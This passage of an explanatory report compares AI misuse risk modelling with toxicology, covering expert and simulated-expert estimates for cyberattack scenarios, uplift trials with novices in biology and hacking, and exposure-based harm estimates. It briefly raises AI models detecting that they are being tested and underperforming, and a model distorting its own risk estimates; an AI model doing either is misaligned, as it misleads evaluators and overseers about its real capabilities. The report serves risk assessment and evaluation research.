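*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

so options with a 40% and a 30% chance give 58% together. Sometimes the attacker can try only one option. A thief might smuggle data out through a hidden network channel or through an insider with a USB stick, but trying one could expose the other. The chance of success then lies between 30% and 40%, depending on how often attackers choose each option.

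The last step uses repeated random draws, as in Chiu and Slob's method for chemicals. Each round takes all its values from the same expert, which preserves any tendency for an expert who is pessimistic about one step to be pessimistic about the others.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They classified attackers on RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateurs to the best state hackers.

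| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Redirecting company invoices through phishing |
| One to three criminals | Extortion with stolen data; selling stolen passwords |
| About ten professionals | Flooding a website with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotaging a regional electricity company; sabotaging a much larger one |
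| A top state's best unit | Stealing weapons designs |

The two indicators of AI capability were Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of about 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. In autumn 2025 the best reported scores were about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. SaferAI approached 43 specialists and nine agreed. The scenario has ten quantities that might change with AI, and each needed an estimate at five levels of difficulty, so every expert had to answer 50 questions twice. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken far more time than specialists could give.

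For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

### What the models estimated

In the ransomware scenario, for example, the researchers estimated that attackers without AI had a 60% chance of getting into the network, a 50% chance of running their malicious code, a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights and a 65% chance of spreading to other machines. Five more steps each had a roughly 80–90% chance of success. Multiplying all nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance of completing the technical part of the attack.

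The next table shows the simulated experts' estimates of how AI would change the four hardest steps. Each cell gives the most likely value, followed by the 90% interval in the AI columns.

| Step | No AI | Best AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Running code | 50% | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Administrator rights | 70% | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
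| Spreading | 65% | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |

These short dose-response curves come from simulated experts' estimates rather than experiments. Most rise modestly, and the uncertainty intervals are much wider than the rise. For the attack as a whole, the 90% interval for the chance of success was 0.4% to 15% with the AI of autumn 2025, and 1.3% to 18% with AI that solves both benchmarks. These intervals could overlap even if every simulated expert expected an increase, because an expert who gives low numbers for the first case will tend to give low numbers for the second. But their width means that the absolute level of risk is very uncertain. Estimated annual damage for this scenario ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion with the AI of autumn 2025.

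AI at the autumn 2025 level increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. AI that solves both benchmarks increased it further. The researchers found no consistent pattern of AI helping mostly weak attackers or mostly strong ones.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and the theft of weapons designs, AI seemed to reduce the risk. Part of the explanation was that the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. The rest was a side effect of the statistics. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method calculates the mean as

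mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the no-AI estimate for some quantity ranges from 0 to 80, with 10 as the most likely value. Its mean is 20. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 21, the mean drops to 11. The estimated risk falls by nearly half although the best guess hasn't changed. The simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI makes any attack less dangerous.

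The ransomware scenario also allows a comparison between real and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. A few very high estimates strongly influenced the human average, so it isn't clear which group was closer to the truth.

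This matters because eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates. In earlier tests, the simulated experts also sided with the more cautious group of human experts. They sometimes expected less help from a model that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense when that model can also solve all the easier ones. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they describe. A capable model might even have an incentive to distort its answers. SaferAI calls the use of simulated experts experimental and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

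### The baseline as an anchor

An animal experiment measures the background rate in its own undosed controls, but the pilot's 25% background rate came from outside forecasters, and the experts saw it before they answered. People tend to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Every final estimate for the easiest task was between 25.5% and 30%. Those estimates may be right, since the task is easy, but the experts might have said 10% or 50% if they hadn't seen the 25% figure.

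A shared baseline lets experts concentrate on the difference AI makes and keeps disagreements about AI separate from disagreements about malware. Their estimate of that difference may also be more reliable than their estimate of the absolute level. But the final probabilities are only as good as the baseline, and data on crime are poor because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet. When the SaferAI researchers looked up what share of ransomware victims pay, they found figures of about 30% in two sources and 56% in a third.

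The researchers acknowledge that experts who review a finished set of baseline numbers may shift their own estimates towards them. They suggest having several experts build baselines separately and comparing the results, although this would cost more. Murray and colleagues also tested one of their reviewers by secretly replacing three of twelve baseline probabilities, and the reasoning behind them, with false ones. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one person and three numbers, and noticing that a number is wrong is easier than arriving at the right one unaided.

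### One AI benchmark for several skills

The method ties each quantity to a single AI benchmark, and sometimes the match is poor. For example, it uses Cybench to estimate attackers' ability to negotiate a ransom, because some Cybench tasks involve cryptography and good encryption puts pressure on the victim. Murray and colleagues say that neither benchmark is ideal for this step. Several of their human experts found it hard to infer anything about negotiation from hacking tasks. One argument in the discussion was that older models tended to be good or bad at everything, whereas newer training methods can make a model much better at programming without making it more persuasive.

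The method also assumes that a model which can solve a hard task can solve every easier one. BountyBench has no human solving times, so the researchers had an AI model rank its tasks by difficulty. The best system then available had solved only the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. To get a single level of ability, the researchers added up these ranks, which came to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to almost the same total, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve those 14 and no others. It had actually solved only two of them, and the other three tasks it solved were ranked as harder.

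One remedy is to use several AI benchmarks for each quantity, but the number of questions grows quickly. With five levels on each of two benchmarks, an expert must consider 25 combinations instead of five. For the ransomware scenario, this would mean 250 estimates per round. For now, SaferAI divides attacks into steps narrow enough for one benchmark to cover. This works for breaking into a server, but it can't help where no suitable benchmark exists. For later versions, the researchers propose estimating an underlying ability from several benchmarks at once, much as item response theory does from individual questions.

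### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is correct only if each probability describes the attackers who got that far. In an invented example, an attack has four steps. Half of all attackers are skilled and succeed 90% of the time at each step, while the other half succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate for a random attacker at any step is 60%, and multiplying four of these gives 13%. The true figure is much higher:

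½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.3⁴ = 33%

Most unskilled attackers fail early, so nearly all who reach the last step are skilled, and 88% of those who reach it succeed. An expert who pictures an average attacker at every step will underestimate the risk.

SaferAI replies that it asks experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before, not for the average attacker's chance. If the experts estimate these probabilities well, multiplying them gives the right answer. In the example, they would have to say 60%, 75%, 84% and 88%, which is a lot to expect from intuition. SaferAI adds that tying the steps to AI benchmarks captures some of the remaining dependence between them, because a more capable model raises several probabilities together. It admits that its calculation leaves out other links. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack that had become easier, but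 the calculation treats the number of attackers and the chance of success separately.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume the quantities in them are independent, and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. But modelling every link is hard because each pair of quantities needs its own estimate, and five quantities have 10 possible pairs while ten have 45. The uncertainty in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of including them.

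A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects that can include the most important links. In the example, the modeller would draw a circle for the attacker's skill, with arrows to all four steps. The network then gives the correct 33%. The modeller can also use it to reason backwards from evidence. If a company discovers an intruder who has passed two steps, the chance that the intruder is skilled rises from 50% to 90%.

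SaferAI's models are formally Bayesian networks too, but they are mostly simple chains of steps. The main alternative that Jackson and colleagues review, from another paper led by Jackson, makes fuller use of the technique. It models the factors that together determine how dangerous AI-enabled hacking is, including the strength of defences, rather than following particular attacks from start to finish. It then calculates the probability that the risk has crossed a limit at which a government or developer should act, for example by pausing a release.

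SaferAI's method requires choosing scenarios in advance, so it can miss attacks nobody thought of. It also assumes that each step either succeeds or fails completely and that defenders don't adapt. The alternative, a Bayesian network, can include defenders, but an ordinary one can't contain loops, so it can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other. It also needs a probability for every combination of a variable's causes. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them because data are sparse.

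SaferAI's approach is more useful for a company that wants to know which step of an attack to defend, while the network may be better for a regulator with a fixed limit. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. If one defensive measure ranks above another in all of them, the ranking may be trustworthy even when the damage estimates differ. However, models that rely on the same few experts or the same AI benchmarks could easily all produce the same wrong ranking.

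### Opinions in place of observations

A toxicologist who doubts a curve can run a larger study, and the additional animals bring the estimated effect closer to the true effect in that species. Asking more experts for estimates of AI attack success brings the average closer to what experts in general believe, which may be wrong. Confidence intervals from the two fields therefore mean different things, even when they look the same on a chart.

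Experts also vary in how well they judge their own uncertainty. In the ransomware study, the researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group average, as people who know they are in a minority perhaps should. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. Nobody could check whether the ranges contained the right answers.

SaferAI's main defence is that the alternatives also have limits. Trials can only test existing models, whereas experts can consider models that nobody has built yet, and developers need such forecasts to prepare safeguards in time. Some trials are also impossible, since nobody can recruit a top state's hackers to measure how much AI helps them steal weapons designs. And when experts publish their reasons alongside their numbers, others can find the exact point of disagreement. In the pilot, this revealed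 that the dispute was about whether competition tasks resemble real attacks, a question researchers can investigate.

Some of the forecasts are also testable. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. The researchers expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. But it would be hard to attribute to AI, because models, criminals and defences all change at once. Controlled trials avoid much of that problem, and SaferAI wants to publish predictions of their results in advance. Its pilot study had already concluded that adding more competition tasks would not settle the experts' disagreement, and recommended measuring how much better people perform with access to an AI model.

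## Measuring AI assistance in trials with people

Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much better people do with an AI model. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups, and both attempt the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, such as breaking into a practice computer network. Both can use the internet, but only one can use AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so if their success rates differ by more than chance can explain, the AI is probably the cause. The group without AI provides the baseline, like the undosed animals in a toxicology experiment. Researchers observe this baseline, whereas in the expert workshops it was an estimate.

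### Percentage points and multiples

The label "uplift study" doesn't specify which quantity a trial estimates, which is one reason why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term. If *p*₀ is the success rate without AI and *p*₁ the rate with it, there are two obvious choices:

Absolute uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Relative uplift = *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀

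A smaller relative increase in the success rate can mean more additional successes. If AI raises the rate from 1% to 3%, a threefold increase of two percentage points, it adds 20 successes per 1,000 people who make the attempt. If it raises the rate from 40% to 60%, a 1.5-fold increase of 20 points, it adds 200.

The choice also matters when someone applies a result to a different group. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, and an analyst wants to estimate its effect on attackers who already succeed 40% of the time. Their success rate would double to 80% if relative uplift stayed the same, but rise only to 45% if absolute uplift did. A third measure, the odds ratio, compares the odds of success, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), with and without AI, and holding it constant gives about 58%. A trial with novices can't show which of these estimates is right.

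Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of accuracy rates. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems that they solved on a computer, and reported that those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by roughly 12 percentage points, from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

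The formula for relative uplift also divides by zero when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose treating an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has given people an ability they didn't have before. That makes sense if the true baseline is zero, but a small control group can miss a nonzero success rate, just as a small study used to set a NOAEL can miss a real effect. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. In a trial that small, one lucky success in the AI group could set off the warning.

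### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest public trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, worked alone on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off, and the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

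The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without AI (6.6%) completed all three. The relative uplift was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The same counts give an absolute uplift of −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −10 to +7.

Before the trial, subject experts and forecasters with good track records predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, a rise of 15 points, or 2.25-fold. The results are hard to reconcile with a 15-point rise, but they don't rule out a 2.25-fold one, because the baseline was about half the predicted 12%. The experts and forecasters overestimated both the novices' unaided ability and, at least in percentage points, how much AI would help them, which is a reason for caution about curves drawn from expert estimates.

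AI did seem to help people get further. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step, and 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated the relative uplift on a typical task at 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis after the main result, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

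### Questions, attack plans and practice networks

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants used models of about the same age but gained much more. None of the problems required laboratory work. On most tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices using AI, so the novices weren't getting everything they could from it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every trial include an AI-only condition to reveal this. AI failed to help on only one test, a virology problem for which both groups had received the key scientific paper. The AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. Part of the uplift on other tests may therefore come from help with finding information, in which case it would depend on what information the control group has.

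Developers have mostly tested planning. Anthropic reports such trials in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, including one in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists relative uplifts of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. These are ratios of scores for written plans, so they don't mean that an attack would be 2.53 times as likely to succeed. Such trials have also been small, some with only eight to ten participants, according to Zhang and colleagues.

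Gupta's team, mostly at Amazon, ran a much larger trial on a model before its release. The 527 participants, who had limited scientific training, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had AI, one had only a search engine, and a third wrote plans with the search engine and revised them with AI the next day. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers counted uplift as material only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift.

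Random assignment made the comparison fair, but the scores were still experts' opinions about plans that nobody carried out. The standard was also strict. It required two separate comparisons to succeed, and correcting for the large number of tests made each one harder to pass. This reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should accept more false alarms because missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake. Their argument is convincing for a first screening, since a developer can follow up a false alarm with another trial.

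The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a hacking trial from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 people, half of them using AI, attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills. Half of the AI users had requests refused, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards, unlike the laboratory trial, in which the filters were off.

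### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. For 80% power, with the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

For a rise from 5% to 10%:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

So the whole trial needs about 860 people. The table shows how much the number depends on the effect and the baseline.

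| Success without AI | Success with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | 770 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points | 430 |
| 5% | 25% | 5 | 20 points | 50 |
| 50% | 55% | 1.1 | 5 points | 1,560 |

Few trials are this large. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials and found a median size of 110 participants. Divided equally between groups, 110 participants are enough to detect a rise from 5% to about 23%, but not a much smaller one. The laboratory trial had only about a one in five chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. Its designers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved much harder. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, and Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance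 novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold rise in the success rate, with 95% power. If 5% of people succeed without AI, that takes about 76 people per group, which is almost exactly the size of the laboratory trial. But a fivefold rise is a poor general standard. If a quarter of people succeed without AI, the rate could rise only fourfold even if AI made every attempt succeed.

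The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A trial with 860 people would cost less than the nearly $11 million this rate implies, because most of the costs don't depend on the number of participants.

Trials need fewer participants when they measure intermediate steps, because more people can complete those steps without AI. If AI doubles the odds of success, researchers need about 510 people per group to detect the effect on a task that 5% of people can do without it, but only 130 on a task that half can do. Toxicologists similarly look for early disturbances in cells instead of waiting for tumours. In both fields, the early effect doesn't always lead to the final one. In the laboratory trial, for example, AI users were ahead at nearly every step but not in the final outcome.

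### More than one dose

Most of these trials compare having some AI assistance with having none, which gives two points on a dose-response curve. Linear, quadratic and threshold curves can all pass through two points, so researchers need several dose groups to tell them apart. They could vary the model, the amount of access or the participants' skill.

Giving groups different models would show how success rises with capability. Anthropic's trial with Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 did this on a small scale, with one control group and two doses. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measured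 the difference between two doses but not the effect of either compared with no AI. With four or five models, researchers could plot people's observed success against the models' benchmark scores and compare the result with the experts' curves.

The amount of access is closer to an ordinary dose, because everyone uses the same model but some people get more hours or tokens. Hong and colleagues checked whether the participants who used AI most did best at growing cells. The odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, and they took this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. The evidence is weak because participants chose their own dose. Stuck participants may ask more questions, just as sick people take more medicine. Researchers would have to assign the amount of access at random to find out whether more access improves performance.

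Skill corresponds to the differences in sensitivity that toxicologists allow for among people, rather than to dose. Researchers can't assign skill, but they can randomize access to AI separately within groups of novices, students and professionals. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for each group, because well-equipped experts may gain less in relative terms while a modest improvement in their abilities matters more. Comparing uplift between groups requires many participants. If the 157 participants in the hacking trial had divided equally into four groups (novices and technical users, each with and without AI), the margin of error on the 13-point gap between the novices' uplift and the technical users' could have been as large as 30 points.

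Adding groups also reduces precision. If success rises in a straight line across four equally spaced doses, researchers need about 1.8 times as many people in total to measure the difference between the lowest and highest dose as precisely as they could with two groups, but they can also check whether success does rise in a straight line. The METR article notes that once a team has recruited participants, giving them another model is easy, so a trial with several models may be more efficient than a series of separate trials.

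### Do the results apply to real attackers?

Trials leave out much of what a real attack involves. Participants in the laboratory trial didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. No one defended the practice networks. These omissions probably make success easier for both groups than it would be in reality, so it isn't clear whether they make uplift look larger or smaller.

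To address this, Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether results on one harmless task predict results on other, similar tasks. They suggest that the prediction should explain at least a quarter of the variation. That would screen out useless stand-ins but leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. Nobody can ethically test whether results on a harmless task predict results on a dangerous one.

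Eight weeks is also short compared with the time a determined attacker might spend. A longer trial would give people more time to learn to use AI well, and 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But it would also give the control group more time to practise. Researchers would have to run a longer trial to find out whether the extra time would increase or reduce uplift.

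The participants were mostly students paid by the hour, and few attackers resemble them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, acknowledges that a representative sample is probably impossible. It argues that trials should aim to explain how different kinds of people use AI and where it helps them. This is a fair scientific defence of the trials, but a risk modeller who needs the success rate of a particular kind of attacker must still make an assumption about how that attacker differs from the participants.

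The control group is also becoming harder to define. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried that AI is now part of so many everyday tools that it is difficult to keep out of a control group. A control group without AI also becomes less realistic each year. A developer deciding whether to release a model might learn more by giving the control group the best publicly available model, since the comparison shows what the new release would add. Total uplift from AI matters more to a government that wants to know how much the danger has risen since people had only search engines.

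The age of the models tested may be the most damaging problem. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and participants gained access to two of them partway through. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with AI. On one of the core tasks, the original study had counted 56 of the 77 AI users as requesting the right materials. Only 29 of them used a workable approach in their final attempt, often because the models had given them wrong advice. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably optimistic, since the people who found a workable approach may have been more able. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no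 longer make several of the important mistakes, so the same trial might well find more uplift today.

The hacking trial's results went out of date even faster. RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself, using two models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. Even technical participants with eight hours and a chatbot had almost never solved the harder challenges. Once a model can do the whole task alone, testing the model may be a better way to predict what a novice could achieve than relying on an old trial in which people asked a chatbot for advice.

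The METR article proposes running large trials about twice a year and using AI benchmarks in between. It accepts releasing a model before the trial results are in only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards afterwards. That rules out releasing downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to work out how uplift depends on AI benchmark scores, and then predicting uplift for each new model. This is curve fitting, which is familiar to toxicologists. But there are few existing trials, and they differ in their tasks, participants and measures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift estimates across such different kinds of study.

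Newer models may also detect that they are in a trial and underperform. Results from Anthropic's trials with experts dipped for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that the dip could reflect the model's behavior under test rather than a loss of ability. A chemical can't change its behavior in this way. A dose-response curve fitted to such data would bend downwards where the models are most capable.

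## From one attacker's chance of success to harm across a population

Even a perfect uplift trial would measure only how much AI improves one person's chance of success. Harm across a population also depends on how many people try, how often they try, how much of the AI's help reaches them and how much damage each success does. Toxicologists use exposure assessment to solve a similar problem, when they know what a dose does to one person but not how many people receive it. AI researchers have recently written equations for a comparable purpose, but they have measurements for only a few of the terms.

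### From contaminated water to a daily dose

For a chemical in drinking water, toxicologists calculate exposure as

Average daily dose = (concentration × daily intake × days exposed) ÷ (body weight × days in the averaging period)

If the water contains 0.007 milligrams per litre, a 70-kilogram adult who drinks two litres of it every day receives a dose of 0.0002 mg/kg/day. For cancer, assessors usually average the dose over a 70-year lifetime, so someone who lives in the town for only ten years has a seventh of that dose. For most other effects, they average over the period of exposure, because later years of clean water don't undo liver damage.

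Assessors repeat the calculation for groups that take in more, because an average for the whole town would hide their higher doses. A five-kilogram baby who drinks 0.75 litres of the same water a day in formula gets about 0.001 mg/kg/day, five times the adult dose.

How much the distribution of exposure matters depends on the dose-response curve. If the linear no-threshold model is right, a thousand people with one unit of exposure each suffer as many cancers in total as ten people with a hundred units each. If there is a threshold at ten units, only the ten heavily exposed people are at risk. AI risk estimates face the same uncertainty, since nobody knows whether giving many attackers a little help does more harm than giving a few attackers a lot.

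### Who is exposed to an AI model

In AI misuse, the nearest equivalent of exposure is how many attackers get how much usable help. Developers partly control this through the release condition. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, gives each release condition a multiplier, with an ordinary public service set at 1:

Exposure multiplier = access × retained capability × throughput × detection failure + leakage

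Access is how many of the relevant attackers can use the model. Retained capability is how much of the model's ability remains after refusals and filters, throughput is how much use the developer allows, and detection failure is how often monitoring misses misuse. Leakage covers ways to bypass all of these controls, such as stealing the model.

In an invented example, identity checks let in half of the attackers, filters leave 40% of the model's usefulness, usage limits halve the amount of use, and monitoring misses half of the misuse. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.05. If leakage adds 0.01, the multiplier is 0.06, and the model does 6% as much additional harm as it would through an ordinary public service. This formula doesn't come from toxicology, but access, retained capability and throughput play much the same roles in it as concentration, intake and duration do in toxicology.

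The parallel with toxicology is weaker for who gets hurt, since the attacker receives the AI's help but other people suffer. The usual summaries of exposure are much less useful here because the average user of an AI model, or even the user at the 90th percentile, will never attack anyone. A developer also can't protect the public by setting a safe dose for each user, because one attacker could harm millions of people. And while people who learn that their water is contaminated will try to drink less of it, attackers seek exposure out, so one who loses access to a model will look for another.

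### Attempts, success and damage

For each attack route, such as phishing or ransomware, the paper's basic equation is

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The additional harm from AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all routes. The researchers then multiply this additional harm by the exposure multiplier for the release condition.

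In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victims $1 million. If AI raises the success rate from 25% to 33%, it adds 80 successes and $80 million of harm. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, total harm rises by $410 million, from $250 million to $660 million.

An uplift trial could help predict only part of that $410 million. The additional attempts would have caused $250 million of harm even at the old success rate, and trials don't measure how many more people will try. With an exposure multiplier of 0.06, the added harm would fall to about $25 million. The original $250 million of harm would remain, because the criminals didn't need the model to cause it.

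### What the equation gives for cybercrime

The researchers started from a baseline of $500 billion in cybercrime damage a year. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reached this figure by adding about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for organizations, and $100 billion in spending on defence. Its 90% confidence interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

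Lukosiute and her co-authors extrapolated their figure for organizations from a British survey. In the survey, 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, and about 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome, with an average cost of £8,260 for the worst incident. That comes to about $730 per business surveyed. They then multiplied this by 3 to allow for other incidents, by the 1.4 million British businesses with employees, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to extend the result from the British economy to the world. They call the factor of 3 a subjective judgement. Even so, their estimate is much more credible than the alternatives they reviewed, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions.

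*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides the $500 billion among ten attack routes and estimates what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. Three of the routes show how the calculation works:

| Route | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Additional harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
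| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disrupting critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |

Together, the ten routes add $67.9 billion in harm a year. Nearly three quarters of this comes from common crimes that take little skill, whereas developers' safety policies mostly describe spectacular attacks.

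The total changes greatly with the release condition:

| Release condition | Exposure multiplier | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Where the table gives a range, the multiplier depends on the attackers' skill.

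The researchers compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's AI law, although the law refers to damage from a single incident and their totals cover a whole year. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%, of its level under public access. The limit would be about 7% if the baseline were $100 billion, and about 0.7% if it were $1 trillion.

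Another $1 billion would raise cybercrime damage by only 0.2%. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to reveal increases from AI directly, so nobody could use crime statistics to check whether a developer had stayed under the limit. An auditor would have to test the safeguards instead, for example by measuring how often someone with false papers passes the identity checks.

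### Which inputs come from measurements

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Total harm without AI | Surveys and market data, scaled up with several judgements |
| Attempts, success and harm on each route without AI | Assumptions, chosen so that the routes add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts with AI | Assumptions |
| AI-assisted success on two corporate routes | 6 complete attacks in 10 runs on a simulated network |
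| AI-assisted success on the other eight routes | Assumptions |
| Release multipliers | Assumptions, with no sources |

The success rate of 6 out of 10 comes from The Last Ones, the AISI network without active defenders, and is the only measurement of the AI model in the calculation. It has little effect on the total, which would still be $49.9 billion if the model had never completed the attack and about $80 billion if it had succeeded every time. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to convert capability into harm, because a much better hacking model could hardly change the answer unless someone also changed the assumed number of attempts.

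The 60% is doubtful as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. The researchers also estimated the success rate by multiplying the probabilities for the separate steps of an attack, and got 8.4%. They acknowledge that these two estimates of the same quantity differ sevenfold, but don't resolve the discrepancy.

The $67.9 billion also includes only harm from the extra attempts. The calculation leaves out AI's help to criminals who would have attacked anyway, although the equation includes it. If those criminals achieved the same success rates as the extra attempts on the six less advanced routes, the total would be about $164 billion. The calculation also omits AI's help to defenders. If that help cancelled half of the additional harm from the low-skill routes, the $67.9 billion would fall to $43.1 billion.

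Despite all this, the conclusion about public access is fairly robust, because $1 billion is small compared with the baseline. The total would fall below $1 billion only if there were about 68 times fewer extra attempts than the researchers assume. On the phishing route, that would mean an increase of 0.3% instead of 20%.

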